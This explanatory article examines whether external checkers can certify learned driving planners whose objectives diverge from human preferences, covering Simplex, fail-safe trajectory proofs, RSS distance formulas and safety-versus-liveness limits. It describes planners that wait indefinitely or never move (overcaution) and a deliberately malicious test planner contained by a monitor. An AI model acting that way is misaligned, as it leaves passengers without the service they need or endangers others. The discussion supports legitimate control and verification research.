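# Can an external checker certify a driving planner whose objectives are misaligned with human preferences?

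## How a learned planner and a checker share the driving

An automated car must decide several times a second where to be over the next few seconds. In many current designs, a neural network called the planner makes this decision. Developers train it on recordings of human driving and often refine it afterwards with scores or comparisons. The planner outputs a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. A trajectory usually covers a few seconds, and a newer one soon replaces it.

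Nobody can tell from a learned planner's weights what it will do on an unfamiliar street, and road testing is of limited help. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses New York taxi figures, which show one critical crash (a death or serious injury) per 134 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated fleet does no worse, a developer would have to drive it about 400 million miles without such a crash, and Koopman and Wagner consider that estimate optimistic.

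Many designs therefore add a checker, a component separate from the planner that accepts or rejects each proposed trajectory before the car drives it. The checker can be ordinary software, which engineers know how to write and verify. It can block dangerous trajectories, but the planner may still rank the remaining ones differently from how the passengers or a cyclist alongside would.

### One planning cycle

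The cycle starts with the planner's inputs. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), these may include camera images, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser light), the car's own motion, detailed maps and the route. Early systems turned a camera image straight into a steering command, but the field has since moved towards planners that output a whole trajectory. This suits a checker well because it can examine the next few seconds of planned driving, whereas a steering command covers only the present instant.

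The checker compares the trajectory with a model of the surroundings. Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021) describe a very simple version in their patent *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*. The checker lays the trajectory over a grid map, simulates the drive cell by cell, and rejects the trajectory if it touches a cell the car cannot cross. They point out that planning a path means searching a space so large that practical planners use complex and partly random methods, while checking means following one given path. A checker can therefore be much simpler than the planner it supervises.

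If the trajectory passes, it goes to the controller, which turns it into steering, throttle and braking. If it fails, the car quickly needs a fallback, such as an alternative trajectory or a controlled stop. An intervention occurs each time the checker rejects a trajectory and the fallback acts.

A moving car cannot simply switch off, so its fallback has to be ready in advance. In the patent's design, a second planner keeps preparing short emergency trajectories. A checker stores one that has passed its test and retests it at every time step, since the road may have changed. These trajectories end with the car at a standstill. Koopman and colleagues illustrate why with a car that swerves round a fallen tree without slowing down. It may then find a boulder that was out of sensor range when the swerve began, and have no room left to stop. A fail-safe trajectory is a fallback that engineers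 have already shown to bring the car to a safe state under the checker's assumptions. It can be short, because Koopman and Wagner estimate that a car needs only a few seconds to reach the side of the road or stop in its lane.

*AutoAgent0* (2026), a research system from four American universities, follows the same cycle with more elaborate parts. Its planner can offer several trajectories at once. A rule-based checker tests them, and the car follows the one the planner ranks highest among those that pass. If none passes, a recovery routine begins in which a vision-language model, which can reason about camera images, picks a manoeuvre from a fixed library (braking, creeping forward, passing to one side, reversing). The checker tests each attempt until one passes.

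The developers tested this on three existing planners in closed-loop simulations, where the car's actions change what happens next. Collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared. In some cases the car avoided a collision by stopping, because no manoeuvre in the library passed the check.

Unlike a pure safety check, the test in *AutoAgent0* gives each trajectory a score that includes progress along the route and lane keeping as well as the risk of collision. A checker can in principle test for anything its designers can write down. Checkers usually test for safety alone, though, which makes the question of human preferences harder.

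### What the planner learns

Training normally begins with imitation. Developers collect many recorded moments, each paired with what an expert driver did next, and adjust the network until its trajectories are as close as possible to the expert's. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers seldom stop there. Once the network is driving, small errors accumulate and carry the car into situations that the recordings hardly cover. Closeness is also a crude measure, because two trajectories can be equally far from the expert's even when one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates for no reason.

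In a second stage of training, the planner learns what imitation leaves out. The training signal can come from a stronger planner acting as teacher, from people or another model choosing the better of two trajectories, or from a formula that gives each trajectory a numerical reward. The formula typically combines collision avoidance, staying on the road, comfort and progress. Such formulas are easy to compute and reproduce, but Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often fail to capture things like whether the car yielded at the right moment.

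A learned planner favours some trajectories over others, and that ranking is its objective. If the planner learned from a reward, part of the objective is a formula that an engineer can read. If it learned purely by imitation, nobody wrote the ranking down, and engineers can discover it only by watching what the planner proposes. An objective is misaligned if it ranks some trajectories differently from the people whom the driving affects. By that standard, probably every planner is misaligned somewhere, not least because passengers and other road users disagree among themselves. How much a misalignment matters depends on where the rankings differ and what the car does as a result.

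### A car behind a double-parked van

Suppose a car is driving along a narrow street with one lane in each direction. A delivery van has double-parked in its lane. To get past, the car must cross the centre line, and another car is coming the other way. Consider three trajectories:

- Trajectory A stays behind the van, and goes on staying there.
- Trajectory B lets the oncoming car go by and then passes the van smoothly, once there is room.
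- Trajectory C pulls out at once and passes too close to the oncoming car.

The checker rejects C and accepts both A and B, but it does not rank A against B. Almost everyone in the street has a preference between them, including the passenger, the driver waiting behind, and very likely the driver of the van. Yang and colleagues observe that this situation is typical, since the question is often which of several feasible trajectories is more appropriate.

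In A, each trajectory lasts a few seconds and keeps the car stopped behind a van, which is perfectly safe. The car waits for ten minutes because the planner proposes the same harmless trajectory thousands of times. A checker that looks at one trajectory at a time detects no problem, because no single trajectory contains the indefinite wait.

If the planner's objective ranks B first, the car drives as people would like and the checker never intervenes. If it ranks A first, the checker never intervenes either, but the car stays behind the van until the van leaves. If it ranks C first, the outcome depends on how many trajectories the planner submits. When it submits a list, as in *AutoAgent0*, the checker removes C and the car drives the planner's next choice, which may well be B. When it submits one trajectory per cycle, the checker rejects C, the fallback takes over, and the car stays behind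 the van. An onlooker could not tell this reckless planner from the timid one that ranks A first, because only the log of interventions would show the difference.

The safety guarantee for such a car is that it never executes a trajectory that fails the checker's test. This guarantee concerns the barrier between the planner and the wheels, so engineers can establish it without knowing anything about the planner's objective. A separate claim is that the planner ranks trajectories as the people affected would. That claim concerns the planner itself and covers all trajectories, including those that pass the test. In the van example, the guarantee rules out C, and the planner's objective alone determines the choice between A and B.

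Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car with a route to complete and planted faults in its high-level commands that would make it, for example, skip a required checkpoint or fall too far behind to finish. With no checker, the car completed 44 per cent of its missions. Adding a checker for driving safety did not change that figure. The checker ran as designed but detected none of the planted faults, because the faulty commands were safe to drive. A checker that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised the figure to 73 per cent. The faults were deliberate and most of the planning was rule-based, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a learned planner goes wrong in this way.

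Robotics engineers have encountered the same problem. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a machine can reach a safe state without finishing its task. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) asks developers to publish how often a robot resorts to its fallback alongside how often it collides, because a robot that stays safe by constantly stopping is not much use. The fallback rate would expose the planner that keeps proposing C, but not the one that prefers A, which never triggers the fallback.

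The distinction matters most when a developer has to persuade others that the car is fit for the road. Certification is a formal finding, usually by a regulator or an independent assessor, that a product meets a stated standard. In an aviation example from *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), the autopilot is certified to the strictest level of a software standard, while the guidance system that commands it is too complex to qualify for more than a lower level. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer normally writes it and may rest part of the argument on a checker.

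### From Simplex to doer/checker

The idea of having a simple component supervise a complicated one came to driving from other fields, including industrial control and radar. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described plants that kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority output. However, the copies shared the same design errors, and voting made upgrades difficult. A new version installed on a minority of the computers was outvoted and had no effect, while a faulty version installed on a majority made the system fail.

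Their answer was the Simplex architecture, which lets a new controller behave differently from the old one as long as the plant stays within set limits, and hands control back when it does not. Sha and colleagues already separated safety specifications, which rule out states that involve damage or injury, from performance specifications, which cover things like how fast the plant responds and how closely it follows its settings. In a demonstration, they had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a pole standing on its end, and invited the audience to rewrite the control software and add any bugs they liked. The bugs did not degrade the control. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

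Sha's later paper explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The system runs the fast program, prevents it from adding, altering or deleting items, and checks that the result is in order, which takes little time. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final answer is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

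The analogy between sorting and driving is good, but it overstates how much the checker covers. People need almost nothing from a sorted list except correct order, and a timer can check the rest. A safe drive can still be slow, jerky or rude, and the safety check leaves those qualities to the planner.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the driving version of Simplex. An advanced controller is designed for comfort, progress and fuel economy as well as safety. A simpler baseline controller is designed mainly for safety, and a decision module switches between the two. The decision module applies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas from the company Mobileye for safe distances and required responses on the road. Hasuo stresses that the safety of the whole system then depends only on the decision module and the baseline controller, though this holds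 only in traffic situations that the formulas cover. In other situations, the advanced controller handles safety on a best-effort basis.

Koopman and Wagner had proposed much the same division of labour for learned driving software in 2016. They assigned every safety requirement to a monitor that uses no machine learning, and classed failures of the learned part as "drivability problems". The patent, which dates from a January 2017 application, calls the part that performs the autonomous control the doer, and the part that confirms its output is safe to execute the checker. The pattern already existed, but in its known form the checker shut down the whole function when the doer misbehaved, which is unsuitable for a moving vehicle. Simplex avoids the shutdown, but its decision logic checks the complex controller and may not detect when the simple one is unsafe, so the simple one has to be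 extremely reliable.

Koopman and colleagues gave a separate checker to each doer, meaning the main planner and the planner that prepares the emergency trajectories. A selector takes the main planner's trajectory if it has passed, the emergency trajectory if only that has passed, and otherwise applies the brakes and cuts the throttle. Either planner can fail in any way, even maliciously, without making the car unsafe, as long as the checkers and the selector work. An unreliable planner still makes the car stop or fall back on its emergency planner more often, which Koopman and colleagues count as a loss of availability.

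## Why the guarantee holds whatever the planner wants

A short proof by induction shows that even a malicious planner cannot make the car unsafe. The car starts with a verified fail-safe trajectory that it can drive, and if it has one in any planning cycle, it still has one in the next.

### The induction

Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* sketches the proof for a design in which the checker also computes the fail-safe trajectories.

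1. The car begins at a standstill, and its fail-safe trajectory is simply to stay there. If the checker rejects the planner's first proposal, the car does not set off.
2. In a later cycle the car is moving, and it has a fail-safe trajectory from the cycle before. The planner proposes a new trajectory. The checker takes the opening part of the proposal and looks for a new fail-safe trajectory that begins where the opening part ends. If it finds one, and the two together pass the collision test, the car drives the opening part and stores the new fail-safe trajectory.
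3. If the checker finds none, it rejects the proposal. The car continues along the trajectory that passed in the previous cycle, including the fail-safe trajectory at its end. It returns to normal driving as soon as a new proposal passes.

The car enters the next cycle with a verified fail-safe trajectory whether the checker accepts or rejects the planner's proposal. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

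Step 3 works only if the old trajectory is still safe after the traffic has moved. A planner usually plans around what other drivers will most probably do, so its trajectory can become dangerous if a driver does something else. The checker tests the trajectory against every movement it treats as possible for the other drivers. Whatever they have done since the last cycle was among those movements, so the earlier check is still valid.

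The proof also needs a definition of safety that still applies after the trajectory ends. If a car is heading for a wall at 50 km/h, a short enough trajectory would end before the crash and so be free of collisions. Pek and Althoff therefore define safety recursively, calling a state safe if the car can get from it to another safe state without colliding. Standing still in a suitable place is safe because the car can stay there. Following another car is also safe at a large enough distance, which the checker calculates with a formula. This definition lets a fail-safe trajectory of a few seconds support a guarantee with no time limit.

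The checker examines only the opening part of the proposal because the area that other road users might occupy grows quickly with time. Several seconds ahead, that area can cover the whole road, so hardly any long trajectory would pass. Pek and Althoff let the car follow the proposal up to the last moment at which an escape still exists, and attach the fail-safe trajectory there. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) use the same induction with an opening part that lasts one planning cycle, a tenth of a second in their simulations. When a proposal fails, their software gradually shifts the proposal's acceleration towards that of the fail-safe trajectory until the result passes.

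### Planners the proof covers

The guarantee holds whether the planner's proposal passes or fails the check. The proof makes no assumptions about how the planner ranked the proposal, how it learned that ranking, or what it will propose next. Even a planner whose objective was to cause a crash could decide only whether the car drives a newly verified trajectory or continues along an older verified one.

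Pek and Althoff tested this on a BMW 7-series. They wrote a deliberately malicious planner that aimed for random speeds and swung from side to side with random frequency and amplitude, and they placed a foam dummy vehicle in the car's lane. The planner accelerated the car to about 10 metres per second and did not react to the dummy. Seven seconds into the planned trajectory, at the last moment when braking would still work, the fail-safe trajectory took over and the car stopped just in front of the dummy. The car avoided collisions in all 127 of their driving experiments. The experiments showed that a real car could compute and follow the trajectories in time. The induction is still needed to establish the result for every planner, because no number of experiments could.

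A human driver can also take the planner's place. Pek and Althoff recorded a person driving in dense traffic around Munich, then ran the checker on the recordings, treating the driver's inputs as proposals. On the drive with the most rejections, the checker rejected 101 of 6,157 proposals (1.64 per cent). Pek and Althoff examined each rejection and judged 47 justified, most often because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead.

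Pek, Koschi and Althoff write in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles with Safety Guarantees* that this generality would let manufacturers change the planner at any time without giving up safety, and that they would have to certify only the safety layer, whose prototype modules come to a few thousand lines of code. The guarantee holds even if the planner stops working, because the car keeps its last fail-safe trajectory in redundant memory and drives it if a computer fault prevents the car from obtaining a new one.

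Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, make a similar argument about systems that choose among several driving behaviours, some of them experimental or learned. In one simulation they deliberately made the lane-change behaviour too optimistic. Without verification, the car pulled out in front of a fast vehicle and the two collided about three seconds later. With verification, the system rejected the lane change and took its next choice, staying in lane until the other vehicle had passed.

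The proof covers useless planners too. If a planner always proposes to stay parked, the checker accepts every proposal and the guarantee holds. Spieker and colleagues give an example from Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze eating dots. Their program makes the character stay in place when every other behaviour fails the check, and they concede that it may then be impossible to complete the level. The car that waits indefinitely behind a double-parked van also satisfies the guarantee without finishing its trip. Because the guarantee holds for every planner, it isn't evidence that any particular planner drives well.

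### What the proof assumes

The guarantee is conditional. The work on fail-safe trajectories relies on roughly these assumptions:

- The car starts in a safe state, and the planning cycle runs reliably.
- The car knows where it is on its map, and the map gives the correct lanes and traffic rules.
- The sensors detect obstacles as soon as they come into view, and the checker knows which areas the sensors cannot see.
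- Other road users keep within stated limits. For vehicles, Pek and colleagues assume a maximum acceleration, a speed above which they do not accelerate further, no reversing in a lane, and no moving into a lane that runs the other way.
- The car follows its trajectory to within a known margin of error.
- The place where the fail-safe trajectory ends really is safe. Orzechowski and colleagues accept a full stop in the car's own lane on an urban street, but not while it is crossing or merging into another lane.

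If another vehicle breaks one of the limits, Pek and colleagues' checker stops assuming that limit for that vehicle and from then on allows for a wider range of movements.

These assumptions also determine what the guarantee covers. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls it *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else follows traffic rules. A driver who breaks the rules may still hit the car. Pek and Althoff claim only that, after such a collision, one could prove that somebody else had broken the rules.

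None of the assumptions is about the planner's objective, but the objective can affect how often the car gets into situations where an assumption fails.

### Why designers take safety out of the reward

Adding a large collision penalty to the planner's reward may not remove the need for a checker. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, explain why it is difficult to train a planner to avoid collisions this way when accidents are very rare.

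A planner learning to overtake might earn a reward between −1 and 1 for each attempt without an accident, depending on whether the car got past and how smoothly. An accident would earn −r, where r is a large number. Reinforcement learning trains the planner to maximise its average reward. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower that average by p times r.

Suppose the developer wants p to be one in a billion (10⁻⁹) and sets the penalty r at 1,000. Accidents then lower the average reward by only a millionth. A reckless policy could easily earn a higher average reward by completing slightly more overtakes, even if it crashed more often. For accidents to count as much as ordinary success and failure, p times r must be around 1, so r must be at least about 1/p, which is a billion here. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask for a much larger penalty than that.

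Such a penalty makes the learning signal extremely noisy. The usual measure of noise is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the variance of the reward is at least

(p − p²)r² − 2p(1 − p)r − (1 − p)²,

which is roughly pr² when the penalty is large. With r equal to 1/p, this comes to about 1/p. So when p is 10⁻⁹, the variance is about a billion, and the reward of a single attempt typically deviates from the mean by about 32,000 (the square root of a billion), although the differences that the planner is supposed to learn from lie between −1 and 1.

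Suppose a developer evaluates a policy on a million simulated attempts. In about 999 out of 1,000 such evaluations, no accident occurs and the policy appears perfectly safe. In the remaining one, a single accident lowers the average reward by 1,000, which outweighs everything else. The developer can learn little from either result about whether a small change to the policy made it safer.

The number of attempts needed is also a problem, because it takes 1/p attempts on average to see one accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work with manoeuvres of about 250 steps, at ten steps per second. If p is one in a billion, seeing one accident would take nearly 800 years of driving on average. They also consider reducing the noise in a standard way, by subtracting an estimate of the expected reward, but that estimate has the same noise.

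The calculation assumes that dangerous situations come up in training as rarely as they do on the road. A developer can stage them more often in a simulator, which makes accidents more common and the signal less noisy. But the developer has to know which situations to stage, and the ones nobody thought of remain as rare as before.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that safety should be a hard constraint outside the learning. In their design, the learned part outputs *Desires*: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and for each nearby vehicle whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. Ordinary software uses these to score each possible trajectory and picks the best-scoring one that satisfies the constraints, such as not leaving the road or coming close to where another vehicle will be at about the same time. The software that builds the trajectory enforces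 the constraints itself, so there is no separate checker afterwards, but the division of labour is much the same.

The reward can then focus on comfort, progress and dealing with other traffic, where success and failure are common enough for the planner to learn from. But such a reward does not discourage collisions, so if the constraints fail to prevent one, the planner will not have learned to avoid it.

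### One constraint, two very different drives

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that cleanly separates the constraint from the objective. A simulated car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights while a pedestrian, another car or both were moving through it. At each step it could brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate.

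Before any training, Bouton and colleagues calculated which of these actions were acceptable in each situation. An action was acceptable if it left the car with a probability above 0.9999 of completing the turn without a collision, assuming the car drove as well as possible from then on. If no action was acceptable, the car took the safest one.

They then compared four policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. One picked at random among the acceptable actions, so it had no objective. Another learned to reach the goal quickly, using only acceptable actions. A third learned without that constraint, from a reward that penalized collisions. The last followed hand-written rules. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision and the average number of time steps to reach the goal, over 10,000 simulations.

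| Policy | One pedestrian | One car | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, constrained | 0.00%; 77.06 steps | 0.00%; 76.28 steps | 0.00%; 87.30 steps |
| Trained, constrained | 0.00%; 17.24 steps | 0.00%; 22.44 steps | 0.00%; 28.47 steps |
| Trained, unconstrained | 0.63%; 22.71 steps | 0.20%; 14.80 steps | 0.96%; 22.16 steps |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%; 41.83 steps | 2.18%; 26.62 steps | 3.62%; 42.05 steps |

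Under the constraint, the random policy and the trained one had the same collision record, but the random one took between three and four and a half times as long. The constrained learner was faster and safer than the unconstrained one in the scenario with one pedestrian, but slower in the other two scenarios.

Despite the zero collision counts, the threshold of 0.9999 allows a small risk, and Bouton and colleagues say that collisions might appear in a longer series of simulations. The simulated road users also behaved according to the model used to calculate the acceptable actions, and the car knew which route each of them would take. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a constraint can work when its assumptions hold, but weaker evidence about real junctions.

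Bouton and colleagues also varied the collision penalty for the unconstrained learner, which received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With a penalty of 5, the trained car stayed at its starting position. A developer who tries to make a car safe through its reward can therefore produce a planner that never moves.

The constraint would not have made the car turn. Bouton and colleagues' condition includes the goal, since it requires the car to avoid collisions until it has completed the turn. But at each step the test checks only whether the car could still complete the turn safely. A car that waits can usually still do so later, so it can pass the test at every step without ever turning.

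### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists explain why waiting passes a test like this by distinguishing safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. "The car never hits anything" is a safety property, and "the car eventually gets past the van" is a liveness property.

Safety and liveness properties differ in how one could discover a violation. Once a system violates a safety property, for example by causing a collision, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. With a liveness property, the system could always still comply later. A car that has waited behind the van for ten minutes may still pass it in the eleventh, so a record of the drive up to now never proves that it won't.

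*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers a monitor that watches a program run and stops it when the next step would break a rule. It proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations become final at some definite moment, and so cannot enforce liveness properties. The monitor has a record only of what the program has done so far, and the program might end at any moment. It must therefore stop the program before that record breaks the rule, even if later steps would have put things right. Any stop must also come after a finite number of steps.

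Schneider illustrates this with a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing. A checker has the same problem with a planner that won't pass the van, because rejecting the plan to wait would only make the car stop, and it is already stopped.

Making the checker stricter does not help. Schneider points out that forbidding additional behaviour never breaks a safety property, even if the rule forbids everything. A checker that rejected every proposal would keep the safety guarantee, but the car would never set off.

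Adding a deadline, such as "the car passes the van within two minutes", turns progress into a safety property, because after two minutes the violation is final. However, Schneider shows that a monitor cannot enforce a similar rule, that no user of a computer system should wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the program. A checker could detect that the car had missed its deadline and call for help, but rejecting more trajectories would only make the car later.

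"Safety" has a broader meaning here than it does on the road. A rule that the car must never brake harder than a certain limit is also a safety property, although its purpose may be comfort. A checker could enforce it by rejecting trajectories that brake too hard, provided that the fallback never needs to exceed the limit. A checker can therefore enforce some of what passengers care about beyond avoiding crashes. But the theorem rules out a guarantee that the car will eventually do something useful if the checker can only stop the car.

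A car's checker does a little more than halt, since it replaces a rejected trajectory with a fallback. Schneider sees no material difference between stopping a program and replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one, and this view fits a fallback that stops the car. A monitor that can add useful actions is more powerful, and can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. The recovery routine in *AutoAgent0* has some of this power, since it may steer round an obstacle. But a fallback that can decide when and how to pass a van is a second planner, and its objective may also be misaligned.

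Engineers can sometimes prove that cars will make progress, but only under stronger assumptions. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) presents a protocol that determines which car may take its intended action and which must settle for a less desirable one. Assuming every car follows the protocol, the paper proves safety in all traffic conditions but progress (liveness) only in sparse traffic. A checker in a single car cannot control how the others behave.

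## How a checker decides that a trajectory is safe

Testing a trajectory against walls and parked cars is fairly easy, because they stay where they are. Other road users move, and the checker has to accept or reject a trajectory without knowing where they will go. Tests differ mainly in how many possible movements they allow for. A lenient test allows for one movement per road user, and a very strict one allows for every movement that is legal and physically possible. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) lies between the two.

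### One predicted path for each road user

The simplest test relies on a prediction of where each of the other road users will most probably go. For each moment of the trajectory, the checker works out the space the car would occupy and the space the others are predicted to occupy. If these spaces overlap at any moment, the trajectory fails.

The prediction can be as crude as assuming that every vehicle keeps its current speed. Suppose the car is 10 metres behind another and both are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Under this assumption the gap stays the same, so the trajectory passes, as it would with a gap of 1 metre. But if the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 25 metres. A follower that takes a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels 70 metres before it stops, so it needs a gap of at least 45 metres to avoid a collision.

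A better prediction would be wrong less often. The checker would still accept trajectories that are safe only if the prediction comes true.

### The RSS following distance

RSS checks a trajectory against the worst behaviour that a driver could reasonably expect from others, rather than the most probable behaviour. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The paper starts from five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way when others fail to give it. A driver should also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another.

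They then turn the rules into formulas. For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as one could reasonably expect, while the rear car speeds up for its whole response time before it brakes. The minimum safe distance d is the gap that just prevents a collision in that case:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

If the result is negative, d is zero. The symbols have these meanings:

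- v₁ is the speed of the rear car, and v₂ is the speed of the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time, between the moment the gap becomes unsafe and the moment the car starts to brake.
- a is the strongest acceleration that the rear car may apply during the response time.
- b is the weakest braking that the rear car may apply after that. Hasuo describes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable.
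- B is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its response time, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

In this example, one car follows another, both at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at a during the response time, covering 21 metres and reaching 22 m/s. It then brakes at b and stops after another 60.5 metres. The front car brakes at B and stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, which takes 2.8 seconds to cover at 20 m/s. The table shows how this distance changes at the same speed when the other values change.

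| Response time ρ (s) | Own acceleration a (m/s²) | Own braking b (m/s²) | Lead braking B (m/s²) | Safe distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 36.3 m | 1.8 s |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 12.8 m | 0.6 s |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 34.1 m | 1.7 s |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 61.5 m | 3.1 s |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | unlimited | 81.5 m | 4.1 s |

The values with a response time of 0.3 seconds come from an example that Hasuo quotes from a study of recorded driving.

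When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may do anything within the limit a during its response time, but must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it stops. If it is already stopped, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction, much as in the proof for fail-safe trajectories, that a car driving this way never hits the car in front. They assume that the front car doesn't brake harder than B or roll backwards.

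In traffic, the checker can apply the rules to each nearby vehicle separately. Each vehicle may limit the car's acceleration, and the car follows the strictest limit. This keeps the calculation small, but it works only if the rules never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of an extra rule requiring a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind. If the car ahead were braking at the same time, the car in the middle would have to accelerate and brake at once.

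When two cars approach head-on, both have to brake, so the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. RSS requires harder braking from the car on the wrong side of the road. Suppose a car passes the double-parked van at 10 m/s while another approaches head-on at the same speed. With a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the passing car and 3 m/s² for the oncoming one, the safe distance is 64 metres. A checker with these values would reject any trajectory that brought the two cars closer than that in the same lane.

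### Causing a crash and being in one

Like the legal safety of fail-safe trajectories, RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash. No driving rule could. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway with other cars on all sides, which has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. A car could avoid such situations only by staying parked. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and is careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

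If every road user followed RSS and kept to its assumptions, there would be no accidents. Hasuo considers such compliance unrealistic, especially with human drivers on the road, but argues that RSS would still help settle who is liable for a crash, namely whoever broke the rules. Manufacturers want clarity on this because unclear liability is a serious business risk.

However, what counts as causing a crash depends on the parameters. Suppose an automated car follows at 12.8 metres, the distance in the third row of the table, and the driver ahead brakes at 10 m/s² because a child has run into the road. In the worst case the automated car needs a gap of 17.8 metres, so it hits the car in front. Under the formula the automated car is not at fault, because the driver ahead braked harder than B, but that driver did nothing wrong either. German traffic law generally requires a gap large enough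 to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, so a court might well blame the automated car. A developer who claims that a car never causes a crash therefore has to defend the chosen value of B as well as the proof.

The law can also require a car to do more than avoid blame. Germany's regulation on autonomous vehicles, reproduced on the traffic-law site Verkehrslexikon, requires the car to avoid a collision whenever it can do so by emergency braking or by swerving without endangering anyone, with no exception for collisions that would be someone else's fault. The fifth RSS rule has a similar purpose. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a duty requires a clear way to tell avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, so that a car doesn't start preparing for an impact it can still avoid.

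### A machine-checked proof of the distance rule

Hasuo noted in 2022 that no computer had checked the existing proofs of RSS rules, and that human errors in them were easy to imagine. One suggestion was to use KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with physical motion. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used it to prove the longitudinal rule, which concerns distances along the lane, for two cars driving in the same direction and for two cars driving towards each other.

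Strauss and Mitsch's model does not specify a particular planner. Each car may choose any acceleration within its limits while the gap is safe, and must make the proper response when it is not. They proved that no sequence of such choices leads to a collision. For cars driving in the same direction, the proof relies on the fact that, at every moment, the rear car would stop behind the front car if the front car braked at B and the rear car at b from then on.

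They also proved that d is the smallest safe distance. If the cars start even slightly closer, some behaviour within the limits ends in a collision. A shorter gap therefore requires different parameters or a different response. Hasuo mentions an extension of RSS that lets the car swerve as well as brake, which makes the rule more permissive.

The proof has several limits:

- It does not cover sideways movement, such as a lane change. A car has to stop before it can reverse its direction along the lane, but it can reverse its sideways direction without stopping, so the same argument does not carry over easily. Strauss and Mitsch leave this case to future work.
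- The model omits tyre friction, which would make the equations of motion much harder to handle.
- The parameters remain symbols. The theorem holds for whatever values a developer inserts, including braking that the car could not achieve on ice.
- Strauss and Mitsch also proved that their translation of controllers into the programming language Python preserves safety, but for this they treated the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

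Zhao and colleagues compare formal proofs, simulation and road tests, and rate the models used in formal proofs as the least realistic. Strauss and Mitsch derive a monitor from such a model to detect when the model no longer matches what is happening. In one simulation, a faulty controller let the rear car accelerate for one time step after it should have begun the proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the collision that followed.

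### Every legal movement of every road user

RSS needs a separate rule for each kind of traffic situation, and Hasuo expects a comprehensive collection to take enormous effort. Set-based verification, the method that supports fail-safe trajectories, applies the same procedure in every situation. The checker first calculates all the places another road user could physically reach by each moment. It then removes the places the road user could reach only by breaking a traffic rule. The car must be able to stay clear of the remaining places.

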